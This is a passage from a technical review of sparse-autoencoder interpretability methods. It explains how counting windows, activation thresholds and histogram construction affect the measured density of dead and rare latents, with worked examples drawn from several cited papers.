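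The window is therefore a training setting as well as a unit of measurement. Gao and colleagues note that $10^{-7}$ is "in some sense the minimum density" in their SAEs, because rarer latents keep receiving AuxK updates, although the small value of $\alpha$ may let some fall lower. Shortening the window to one million tokens would extend these updates to latents up to ten times as dense and produce a different SAE. The reported dead share is also weaker evidence when its window matches the flag's, because the training procedure is designed to reduce that number. He and colleagues use no auxiliary loss, because dead features are "rarely an issue" in their SAEs, so their choice of window affects only what they report.

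### Why the finished SAE gives a different count

A training counter records when latents fire while the SAE's weights are still changing. A latent that fired 50 steps ago may still count as live even though its weights have since changed and it can no longer fire. Conversely, a latent that has just become able to fire counts as dead until a token activates it. The weights have little time to change over 76 steps but can change a great deal over the 12,500 steps used by Bricken and colleagues.

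Some training procedures also alter the SAE between the last training step and the evaluation. Gao et al. keep an exponential moving average of the weights with a coefficient of 0.999, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, or 131 million tokens. The averaged SAE differs from the one whose firings the counter recorded. He et al. train with TopK and then replace it with a fixed threshold, chosen so that $K$ latents are active on average. A latent that always narrowly missed the top $K$ during training could start firing after this change.

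The count also depends on when in training it is taken. Gao et al. found that with AuxK or the matched initialization, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. They also noticed, anecdotally, that it fell when they lowered the learning rate of an SAE after its main training. He et al. found that if $K$ stayed fixed from the start, some latents first became active only about halfway through training. They fixed this by starting with a much larger $K$ and reducing it over the first 10% of steps. Without that schedule, a count taken a quarter of the way through would have treated as dead some latents that later became active.

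Changing the window would change the measured share of dead latents even if the weights stayed the same. With the two windows that Simon, Adams and Zou use, the training counter would count about 28% of the model dictionary's latents as dead, and the evaluation would count 42%. This affects their own SAEs much less because their latents are denser.

It can be hard to tell which kind of count a paper reports. Chaudhry and colleagues define their dead percentage over a window of training steps, but they also say the figures in their tables come from a final pass over held-out documents, 5,000 for Pythia and 20,000 for Llama. Reproducing their figure of about 80% dead latents for a TopK SAE on Llama would require knowing which of the two methods produced it.

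### Recovery from one window to the next

Chaudhry and colleagues define a recovery rate to measure how many dead latents come back. Let $m_i$ be the largest absolute activation of latent $i$ in a window. The recovery rate compares two consecutive windows:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{m_i^{\mathrm{prev}} \le \varepsilon\}\,\mathbf{1}\{m_i^{\mathrm{curr}} > \varepsilon\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{m_i^{\mathrm{prev}} \le \varepsilon\}}$$

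The denominator is the number of latents that were dead in the first window, and the numerator is the number of those that fired in the second. The paper reports no measured values. Its Pythia runs lasted 25,000 steps, so if the 10,000-step windows do not overlap, each run contains only two complete windows and yields one comparison.

The recovery rate can be positive even when training has revived no latents. If the model dictionary's weights are frozen, an average of 13,490 of its 100,000 latents have a zero count over a million tokens, and 5,090 of those fire during the next million, giving a recovery rate of 38%. If 10% of the dictionary could never fire, the rate would drop to about 21%.

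Comparing recoveries with new deaths removes most of this ambiguity. In a frozen SAE reading the same kind of text, a latent is as likely to go from silent to active as from active to silent. About 5,090 latents would appear to die while another 5,090 appear to recover, and the number counted as dead would stay the same. If recoveries clearly outnumber new deaths during training, that suggests latents are really reviving. Running the finished SAE over two windows would also give a baseline recovery rate in the absence of training.

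Counting within one batch is the extreme case of a short window. Chaudhry and colleagues log the share of latents that stay inactive throughout a batch, but warn that it is noisy and often marks rare semantic features as dead. On a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent with density $10^{-5}$ has a 96% chance of a zero count, and 84% of the model dictionary would look dead. A per-batch figure can reveal a sudden collapse in training, but it is a poor measure of how many latents work.

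### Latents that cannot fire

More counting would not rescue the 72% of latents that died on AlphaFold3. Simon, Adams and Zou measure the cause, an offset shared by all the activation vectors, with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each of its entries. A high $\gamma$ means that the offset is large compared with the differences between the vectors. When training starts, the biases are zero, and a latent with encoder direction $w_i$ has the pre-activation

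$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. Suppose one entry of $x$ is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. An encoder weight of −0.01 on that entry lowers the latent's pre-activation by about 10 on every token, so the latent never fires, while a weight of +0.01 raises it by the same amount, so under ReLU the latent fires on every token.

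This leads to a formula for the share of latents that are dead before training begins. If the encoder directions are random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions, the fixed term varies across latents with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The second term varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ tokens, its largest value is roughly $C$ of these standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A latent whose fixed term lies further below zero than that never fires, so

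$$P(\text{pre-activation always negative}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The dimension $d$ cancels out. The number of tokens remains, but it has little influence, because $C$ rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 when $N$ grows from ten thousand to a million. The rare latents of the model dictionary behave quite differently:

| Apparent dead share | $N = 10^4$ | $N = 10^5$ | $N = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
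| Offset with $\gamma = 5$ | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| Offset with $\gamma = 15$ | 40% | 39% | 38% |
| Model dictionary, all latents live | 75% | 42% | 13% |

TopK increases the share of dead latents, because a latent needs both a positive pre-activation and a rank among the top $k$ of $n$ latents on some token to fire. The formula becomes $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$ with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. For AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is about 15, the formula gives 98%, which matches the share Simon, Adams and Zou measured at initialization.

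They tested the relationship on 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents with permanently negative pre-activations and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top $k$. In synthetic data where they set $\gamma$ themselves, the number of dead latents rose with it every time, which is evidence that a higher $\gamma$ causes more latents to die. The formula overstates death in some layers of the protein model ESM3 because it assumes normally distributed signals. In one of those layers, the largest signals typically reached eight standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, and they activated latents that the formula predicted would be dead.

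Training can revive these latents, but at very different speeds. In synthetic runs with a $\gamma$ of 20, latents that were dead only because TopK did not select them revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the selected latents shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations revived only after the SAE's bias learned the offset. For a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. AuxK could not directly revive latents with negative pre-activations, because it applies ReLU first and so gives them no gradient.

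The total dead count can also stay flat despite high turnover. During the main period of revival, at a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, roughly one latent fell below zero for each one that entered the top $k$, so the count looked flat even though the recovery rate would have been well above zero.

If the offset causes the deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon, Adams and Zou removed it by starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations, which is called mean-centering. This cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3. By the end of training on one ESM3 layer, about 75% of latents were dead in the ordinary SAE and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with mean-centering. The recovered capacity was useful. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary one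 with 8,192 captured 73.

At the middle layer of the genomic model Evo1, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization after centering. Four of the 4,096 principal components of its activations account for 99% of the variance, so TopK always selects the latents aligned with those four directions. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead latents too. A low $\gamma$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining silent latents fire rarely rather than never. Large learning rates or sparsity penalties can also kill latents during training.

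### Telling rare latents from dead ones

The simplest way to tell rare latents from dead ones is to keep counting and see whether the dead share levels off. In the table above, going from 100,000 to 1 million tokens removes more than two thirds of the apparent deaths in the model dictionary but hardly any of those caused by a strong offset.

A second test uses pre-activations, which an ordinary count ignores. ReLU maps pre-activations of −0.01 and −10 to the same zero, although a latent at −0.01 is much closer to firing. Simon, Adams and Zou tracked each latent's largest pre-activation across their evaluation inputs during training. For latents that started with permanently negative pre-activations, this maximum rose slowly towards zero as the bias learned the offset. When they froze the bias, the maximum did not change.

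A latent's average distance below zero can be measured in standard deviations of its own pre-activations. If these are normally distributed, a latent whose average is 4.3 standard deviations below zero fires about once in 100,000 tokens. At five standard deviations it fires about once in 3.5 million tokens, and at six about once in a billion. Whether a latent can fire is therefore partly a matter of degree, and with the heavy tails seen in ESM3, a latent at six standard deviations may fire quite often. For a TopK SAE, the relevant distance is to the $k$-th largest pre-activation on the same token, since a latent's pre-activations can all be positive without ever ranking in the top $k$.

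Researchers can also look for the cause directly by computing the fixed term $w_i \cdot (\mu - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc},i}$, where $b$ is the SAE's learned bias. This requires only the weights and the mean activation. A strongly negative value for most silent latents suggests an offset that training has not absorbed, and retraining with mean-centering would test that explanation. Researchers should rescale each token to the same length before comparing models by $\gamma$. On the vision model DINOv3-7B, Simon, Adams and Zou found that the unscaled ratio was negatively correlated with latent death across layers (−0.61), because the layers with the worst offsets also had the largest differences in length between tokens.

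The code that counts firings on a finished SAE can also store each latent's largest pre-activation, or its smallest distance from the TopK cut-off, along with the mean and variance of its pre-activations. These few extra numbers per latent show which latents with zero counts are worth checking over a longer window, without a separate experiment.

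## What counts as active: the effect of the activation threshold

Raising the activation threshold above its usual value of zero changes every firing statistic, even though the SAE, the text and the counting window stay the same. Density is therefore a function of the threshold $t$:

$$p_i(t) = P\big(f_i(x) > t\big)$$

At $t = 0$, a latent's measured frequency is the share of tokens on which it has any positive value. Raising $t$ can only lower this frequency or leave it unchanged. How quickly it falls depends on how many of the latent's values lie just above the threshold.

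Consider two invented latents whose positive values follow exponential distributions, in which small values are the most common. The weak latent is positive on 2% of tokens, with an average value of 0.2 when it fires. The strong latent is positive on only 0.5% of tokens, with an average value of 2. An exponential value with mean $\mu$ exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t/\mu}$, which gives these densities:

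| Threshold $t$ | Weak latent | Strong latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 1.21% | 0.48% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.39% |
| 1 | 0.013% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.00009% | 0.18% |

At a threshold of zero, the weak latent is four times as dense as the strong one. The order reverses at a threshold of about 0.31, and at 0.5 the strong latent is more than twice as dense. At a threshold of 2, the weak latent fires about 0.9 times per million tokens, so it has a 40% chance of looking dead in a sample of a million tokens. A higher threshold therefore requires counting over more tokens.

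### Where each architecture draws the line

With ReLU, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation is above zero, and some small positive activations occur when the latent's concept is absent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. Lowering the encoder bias would remove the spurious activations, but it would also shrink the genuine ones.

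When a concept is rare, even a low rate of false firings matters. Suppose the concept appears on 0.1% of tokens, and on all other tokens the latent's pre-activation is normally distributed with a mean three standard deviations below zero. The pre-activation will be above zero by chance on 0.135% of those other tokens, so 57% of the latent's firings will be false. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation reduces the false share to 3%, provided the genuine activations are well above the new threshold.

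JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, and the latent's output is either zero or above $\theta_i$. Every counting threshold between zero and $\theta_i$ therefore gives the same density. ReLU outputs can be arbitrarily small positive values, so even a small counting threshold can lower the measured density.

With TopK, the activation threshold varies from token to token, and on a token that carries little information even a small value can be among the $k$ largest. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK activated very few latents on the beginning-of-sequence token, where TopK would have activated $k$.

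Researchers can also change $k$ after training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) took TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at an L0 of 32, 64 or 128 and ran them at many other values. Running a TopK SAE at $k = 64$ instead of 32 doubles the sum of its densities without changing its weights, as long as every token has at least 64 positive pre-activations.

### BatchTopK in training and in use

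During training, whether a BatchTopK latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. To set the fixed threshold used afterwards, Bussmann and colleagues find the smallest positive value that survives in each of a number of batches and average these minimums:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big(\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$ after the selection. The thresholded form agrees exactly with the batch selection only if every batch has the same cut-off, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the two "equivalent". *Priors in Time* (2025) meets this condition in its mathematical analysis by treating the entire dataset as one batch.

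As an exaggerated example of how firing rates can shift, suppose the cut-off is 1 in half the batches and 3 in the other half, so $\theta$ is 2. A latent whose positive values all lie between 1 and 2 fires in half the batches during training and never fires afterwards. A latent whose positive values all lie between 2 and 3 also fires in half the batches during training, but afterwards it fires whenever its value is positive. Its density doubles if those values are spread evenly over the batches. The effect should be much smaller with large, well-shuffled batches. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, so at $k = 32$ the cut-off in each batch is the smallest of 131,072 retained values, which should vary little from batch to batch.

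*MetaSAEs* (2026) instead gives each latent its own threshold, chosen on five million tokens so that the latent's firing rate best matches its rate under batch selection. This preserves the training densities by design, although a latent may fire on different tokens than under batch selection. The match is rough for the rarest latents. A latent with a density of $10^{-6}$ would fire about five times in the calibration sample, which gives its target rate a relative error of 45%.

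Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK's global threshold was much higher than JumpReLU's learned thresholds. BatchTopK's threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, because a lower threshold lets more latents fire. JumpReLU's thresholds rose with L0, perhaps to offset an encoder bias that was also rising. A counting threshold between the two levels could remove many of the JumpReLU SAE's firings without removing any of the BatchTopK SAE's.

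### Why a fixed cut-off depends on scale

Zero has the useful property that rescaling a latent's values does not change which of them exceed it. A fixed positive cut-off $\varepsilon$ lacks that property. If all of a latent's values are multiplied by $c$, its density at $\varepsilon$ becomes

$$P\big(c f_i(x) > \varepsilon\big) = p_i(\varepsilon/c)$$

At a cut-off of 0.1, the weak latent in the table has a density of 1.21%. If its activation values were ten times smaller, its density at the same cut-off would be 0.013%, while its density at a cut-off of zero would still be 2%.

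The scale of a latent's values is partly arbitrary. It depends on the length of the model's activation vectors, which varies between models and layers. It also depends on how the dictionary divides scale between its encoder and decoder, since smaller latent values with longer decoder directions give the same reconstruction.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to the production model Claude 3 Sonnet, corrects for both. It multiplies the activation vectors by a constant so that their average squared length equals the number of entries $D$, and it defines a latent's activation as $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, which stays the same however the scale is divided between encoder and decoder. But cut-offs for normalised SAEs are comparable only if the SAEs use the same convention. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the average squared length to 1,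 so for vectors with 4,096 entries, a cut-off of 0.1 on their scale corresponds to 6.4 on the *Scaling Monosemanticity* scale.

Even under a shared convention, the same cut-off can affect SAEs differently. If the active directions on a token are nearly orthogonal, the squared latent values add up to roughly the squared length of the vector, so a typical active latent has a value of about $\sqrt{D/L_0}$. With $D = 4{,}096$, that is 8 at an L0 of 64 but only 4 at an L0 of 256, so the same cut-off would remove a larger share of firings from the less sparse SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also have artificially small values, and that TopK avoids this shrinkage.

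A few extreme tokens can also distort the normalising constant. At one layer of GPT-2 large, *MetaSAEs* reports an average vector length of 133 with a standard deviation of 225. The root-mean-square length is therefore about 261, so after normalisation the average token has about half the intended length.

These effects are small when the cut-off is tiny. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) masks the positions where a latent fires most strongly and discards the latent if no remaining value exceeds $10^{-6}$. At that cut-off, the weak latent would lose about one firing in 200,000. The small $\varepsilon$ in some definitions of a dead latent also has little effect if it is far below the latents' usual values.

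### What weak activations contain

The argument for a higher threshold is that weak activations are less specific. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 98% of the tokens on which its activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Weak activations were still informative, since 25% is about 190 times Arabic's share of the training data.

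The matching latent from a second model, trained with a different random seed, was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but counting every activation above zero could still give them quite different densities, because the less specific latent has more weak activations on unrelated text.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well texts matched a latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The blog post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* observes that, for a latent that responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, the median text on which it fires is rated irrelevant to the bridge. The post roughly estimates from the graph that the description holds only for very high activations, which are less than 10% of the total.

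Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested the whole range of activation strengths on TopK SAEs with $k = 32$. They divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. The evaluator, a person or a language model, saw four texts from one group and one text that did not activate the latent, and had to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in the weak groups.

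In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the latent and the odd one out differed only in activation strength. A language model found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time, so strong and weak activations differ in content. It found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. These results probably overstate how meaningful weak activations are in general, because TopK kept only the 32 largest values on each token, while a ReLU SAE doesn't filter its weak activations this way.

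### Counting above a pooled median

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, count only the stronger activations. They propose that a language model's representations are sums of fixed "atomic" features, and that larger SAEs recover more of these, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn each text into a single vector. A latent's density is therefore the share of texts in which it counts as active, measured on about 90 million texts per model.

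For each SAE, they pool all positive activations across latents and texts and take the median, $\tau_{\mathrm{SAE}}$. A latent's prevalence on a corpus $D$ of $|D|$ texts is then

$$p_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\{f_i(x) > \tau_{\mathrm{SAE}}\}$$

Using the pooled median as the threshold removes the problem of overall scale, because doubling every activation also doubles the median, but it still favors latents with large activations. If the two latents in the table formed a complete dictionary, their pooled median would be about 0.185, and the weak latent would lose 60% of its firings while the strong one would lose 9%. Using a separate median for each latent would halve both densities, leaving their order the same as with a threshold of zero.

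The pooled median also limits average prevalence. An SAE with $m$ latents has at most $k$ positive activations per text, and at most half of all positive activations across the texts exceed the median, so average prevalence cannot exceed $k/(2m)$. This limit is 3.1% for the smallest SAE ($k = 32$) and 0.049% for the largest ($k = 128$). Peng and colleagues found that larger SAEs had about as many common latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. They acknowledge that the limit explains part of that tail.

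They then asked whether common latents are more likely to reappear in larger SAEs. They counted a latent as persistent if every larger SAE had a matching direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, a random persistent latent was more prevalent than a random non-persistent one 80–82% of the time for one model and 82–92% for the other. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs. Leaving out latents with zero prevalence lowered the ranges only slightly, to 79–82% and 79–91%. A latent with zero prevalence may still activate, but only below the median.

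Peng and colleagues repeated the persistence analysis with matching thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. These thresholds set how similar two latents must be to count as a match, so varying them does not test the choice of activation threshold. Recomputing prevalence with the activation threshold set to zero and to a higher quantile would show how much the link with persistence depends on using the median.

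### Choosing between zero and a higher threshold

A threshold of zero is the natural choice for questions about the SAE itself. It needs no tuning, does not depend on the scale of the activations, and counts exactly the latents that contribute to the reconstruction, so the densities add up to the SAE's L0. It is also the right threshold for finding dead latents, because a higher threshold can misclassify latents that fire only weakly as dead.

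A higher threshold makes more sense when density is meant to show how common a concept is. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the share of documents in which a latent is present as the probability that its concept appears. It ignores activation size because researchers do not yet understand well what size means. That is a fair reason not to read a value of 4 as twice as much of a concept as a value of 2, but counting every activation above zero gives a barely positive value the same weight as a strong one. Most of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic latent were not Arabic.

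Strong activations also affect the model's output more, although the evidence is clearest for small models. Bricken and colleagues point out that in their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation, but for larger models the argument is partly heuristic. A reply to the blog post counters that removing small activations still worsens the model's predictions, though by less, so a count that ignores them misses part of the latent's effect.

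The post suggests hiding activations below about half of a latent's maximum. Density measured with this threshold again depends on the number of tokens counted, because a longer count tends to find a larger maximum. If activation values are exponentially distributed with mean $\mu$, the maximum of $n$ firings is about $\mu \ln n$, and a firing exceeds half of it with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. Counting a hundred times as many tokens would then cut the measured density tenfold.

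Weighting each firing by its strength avoids a cut-off altogether. A latent's average activation over all tokens equals the area under its density curve:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f_i(x)\big) = \int_0^\infty p_i(t)\,dt$$

This gives 0.004 for the weak latent and 0.01 for the strong one, so the strong latent ranks higher even though it fires a quarter as often. The averages still depend on scale, but each latent's share of the dictionary's total activation doesn't depend on it, as long as the decoder directions have equal length.

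When labelled examples of a concept exist, researchers can use them to choose the threshold. Peng and colleagues did this for word prefixes, cities and species. For each label, they tried every latent on one part of the data, using each positive value it took as a threshold. They kept the latent and threshold with the best F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, and evaluated them on the rest of the data. Most latents have no such labels, but researchers can report their density at thresholds of zero and several quantiles of the pooled positive activations. Once the quantiles are fixed, this takes one pass over the text, and ten thresholds for 131,072 latents require only 1.3 million counters.

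## How density histograms are built and misread

Once a researcher has chosen a text, a counting window and an activation threshold, they can count how often each latent fires. A large dictionary has too many counts to read one by one, so papers usually plot them as a density histogram. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) calls the histogram a good measure of SAE quality and one of the most important things to get right when tuning. But the low end of the histogram depends on the counting and plotting choices as well as on the SAE.

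### Building the histogram

To build a density histogram, researchers count how often each latent fires, divide by the number of tokens, take the base-10 logarithm, and sort the results into bins. A latent that fires 40 times in a million tokens has a measured density of $4 \times 10^{-5}$ and a logarithm of about −4.4. If bins are half a unit wide, that latent adds one to the bar between −4.5 and −4. Bloom considers a histogram healthy when most latents have densities from $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ up to $10^{-3}$, few are above $10^{-2}$, and few never fire.

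Without the logarithm, nearly every latent would land in the first bar, but the logarithm also compresses the upper end of the scale. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* describes one latent that is active on 99.3% of samples and another on 86.8%. Their logarithms are −0.003 and −0.06, so even bins 0.1 wide put both in the same bar as every other latent active on more than 79% of samples.

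The bars also count latents, not firings. In the model dictionary used earlier, $\log_{10} p$ follows a normal curve with mean −5 and standard deviation 1, so the tallest bar is at $10^{-5}$. Weighting each latent by its density raises the mean by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to −2.7. Half of all firings therefore come from latents denser than about 0.002, which make up about 1% of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* cites a smooth histogram without a large mass near zero as a sign that its SAE uses its latents well, but such a histogram is compatible with very unequal use.

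### Where the zeros go

A latent that never fires has a density of zero, which has no logarithm. Many plotting scripts therefore add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each measured density, which puts these latents in a bar at $\log_{10}\varepsilon$. The blog post *Domain-specific SAEs* instead replaces zeros with $10^{-8}$ and warns readers that the resulting spike is artificial. It labels the latents in the spike dead, but the densities were measured on web text, where one latent that responds to associativity in mathematics textbooks never fired.

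The gap between this spike and the other bars has no meaning. Over a million tokens, the 13,490 silent latents in the model dictionary would appear two units below the rarest active latent if $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and four units below it if $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$.

A large constant distorts the histogram more because it also moves latents that fired. With a window of ten million tokens and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, latents that fired between one and ten times should spread over a full unit, from −7 to −6. Adding the constant moves them to between −5.96 and −5.70, next to the latents that never fired, which sit at −6. Together they form an artificial peak.

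Leaving out the zeros avoids giving them an invented position but hides how many there are. If the bars show percentages of the plotted latents, leaving out the zeros also makes every remaining bar about 16% taller in the model dictionary. Printing the number of zeros and the counting window beside the plot solves both problems.

### False peaks at the resolution limit

The histogram also has gaps just above the zeros, because firing counts are whole numbers. With $N = 10^6$, one firing gives a log density of −6, two give −5.70, three give −5.52 and four give −5.40, and no latent can fall between these values. The table below compares the expected histogram of the model dictionary with 100,000 latents to the histogram of its true densities.

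| $\log_{10}$ density | Firing counts in this bin | Latents by measured density | Latents by true density |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.0 to −5.9 | 1 | 8,580 | 2,540 |
| −5.9 to −5.8 | none | 0 | 2,780 |
| −5.8 to −5.7 | none | 0 | 3,010 |
| −5.7 to −5.6 | 2 | 6,130 | 3,230 |
| −5.6 to −5.5 | 3 | 4,730 | 3,430 |
| −5.5 to −5.4 | none | 0 | 3,600 |
| −5.4 to −5.3 | 4 and 5 | 7,040 | 3,750 |
| −5.3 to −5.2 | 6 | 2,750 | 3,870 |
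| −5.2 to −5.1 | 7 | 2,400 | 3,940 |
| −5.1 to −5.0 | 8 and 9 | 4,020 | 3,980 |

The histogram of true densities rises steadily towards its peak at −5, while the bars for the measured densities jump up and down, and the tallest contains the latents that fired once.

A reader would probably recognise such a comb as an artifact, but smoothing makes it harder to spot. If we replace each latent with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed histogram is about 34,500 latents per unit high at −6, drops to 19,000 near −5.85, and climbs to about 39,000 at −5. It appears to show two groups of latents, although the dictionary has only one.

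Wider bins do not reliably help. With bins half a unit wide, the three bars from −6 to −4.5 contain about 19,400, 16,200 and 19,900 latents, so the middle bar still dips. The true counts are 15,000, 19,100 and 19,100.

One remedy is to treat a count of $c$ as the range from $c - 0.5$ to $c + 0.5$ and divide the number of latents by the width of that range on the logarithmic axis. The latents that fired once then spread over 0.48 units, at a height of 18,000 per unit. The heights for counts of two, three and four are 27,600, 32,400 and 35,100, so the false peak disappears. A longer window also works, but only by moving the false peak to lower densities.

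### What moves the main peak

The main peak is much easier to measure than the low end, but researchers can still misread its position. Bloom trained one SAE with 24,576 latents on each of twelve layers of GPT-2 small. The companion report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, observes that the main peak's density rises from layer to layer and suggests that later layers may contain more features.

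The latents' densities add up to L0, which rose from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. The average density of the live latents therefore had to rise from 0.06% to 0.29%, whatever the layers contain. Bloom plausibly attributes the higher L0 to longer activation vectors in later layers. Longer vectors increase the reconstruction error quadratically but the L1 penalty only linearly, so the same penalty constant has a weaker effect on sparsity.

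*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the peak moves right and sharpens as $k$ increases. Doubling $k$ doubles the mean density by definition, and some of the sharpening could come from counting noise. A latent with four expected firings has a relative error of 50%, which spreads the base-10 logarithm of its measured density by about 0.2. With 100 expected firings, the spread is only 0.04. Raising $k$ gives latents more expected firings and so reduces this noise, which can narrow the measured peak even if the true one doesn't narrow.

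### The ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues wanted every latent to end training either meaningful or completely dead, but many were neither. In the histogram for the A/16 run, latent densities peaked near $10^{-5}$ and again near $10^{-7}$. They named the latents around the lower peak the ultralow density cluster and attributed it to SAE training rather than to the language model.

A peak at $10^{-7}$ could in principle consist of latents that fired only once. The appendix does not state the counting window, and if it were exactly ten million tokens, every latent that fired once would land at $10^{-7}$. With 100 million tokens, the size of the sample behind the paper's feature visualizations, a latent at that density would have fired about ten times. The weights provide better evidence because they do not depend on the window. In runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty,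 the two groups often overlapped in density but separated clearly once the researchers also plotted each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half had a density below $10^{-4}$. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, while their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The same encoder direction appeared with a different random seed, so Nanda suspected it reflected something real about the language model. But when he forced the SAE to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around another one.

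A commenter proposed that these latents were still dying. A latent's encoder weights change only when it fires, so a latent that fires less often learns more slowly and could take a very long time to die. Its density would then depend on when training stopped. The commenter also had an explanation for the shared direction. If training pushes useless latents to fire as little as possible, they should all move towards whichever direction puts nearly all the data on the inactive side.

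A simple calculation shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose that each firing lowers a latent's density by a fixed fraction $\eta$. The latent fires $p$ times per token on average, so after $T$ tokens of training

$$\frac{dp}{dT} = -\eta p^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(T) = \frac{1}{1/p_0 + \eta T}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting density. Once $\eta T$ is much larger than $1/p_0$, the starting density hardly matters. With $\eta = 1/800$ and eight billion tokens, the length of the runs by Bricken and colleagues, latents that start at $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ both end up very close to $10^{-7}$. Doubling the training would halve their density. The value of $\eta$ is chosen to match the observed peak, so the calculation shows only that the idea is workable.

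The direct evidence is mixed. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more of the cluster, as the commenter's account predicts. In Nanda's run, however, the rare latents became more common after about 1.6 billion tokens, and most ended with frequencies between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$. That run is not a clean test, because Nanda regularly reset latents with frequencies below $10^{-5}$, which stopped them from fading gradually.

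Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) reports preliminary results that fit well with the commenter's account. The latents in the cluster had almost all of their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. Other latents had similar weight on those neurons but also had substantial weight elsewhere.

Anthropic blamed the L1 penalty. For an active latent, the loss changes with the latent's value at the rate

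$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = \lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The second term is large when the latent's direction $d_i$ helps reduce the reconstruction error. When the direction isn't useful, this term averages close to zero, and the penalty $\lambda$ pushes the latent's activation down whenever it fires. The weights on the weakly active neurons can easily produce this decrease. After the SAE subtracts its bias, the inputs from these neurons are nearly constant, so weights of the opposite sign lower the pre-activation on every token, just as a negative encoder bias would. The same inputs are available to all the failing latents, which explains why they share a direction. That direction would also appear with any random seed, since the inputs come from the language model. The cluster can therefore reflect a real property of the model's activations without representing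 any of the model's concepts.

The offset that Simon, Adams and Zou studied makes latents dead before training starts, whereas training creates the harmful weights in the ultralow cluster. A later training method from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a small penalty to latents while they are inactive. The penalty gives them a gradient that the ordinary loss doesn't provide, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

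### Telling a training artifact from a counting artifact

Both kinds of artifact can put a second peak at the low end of a histogram, but only a training artifact involves latents that really behave differently. Counting the same finished SAE over ten times as many tokens separates them:

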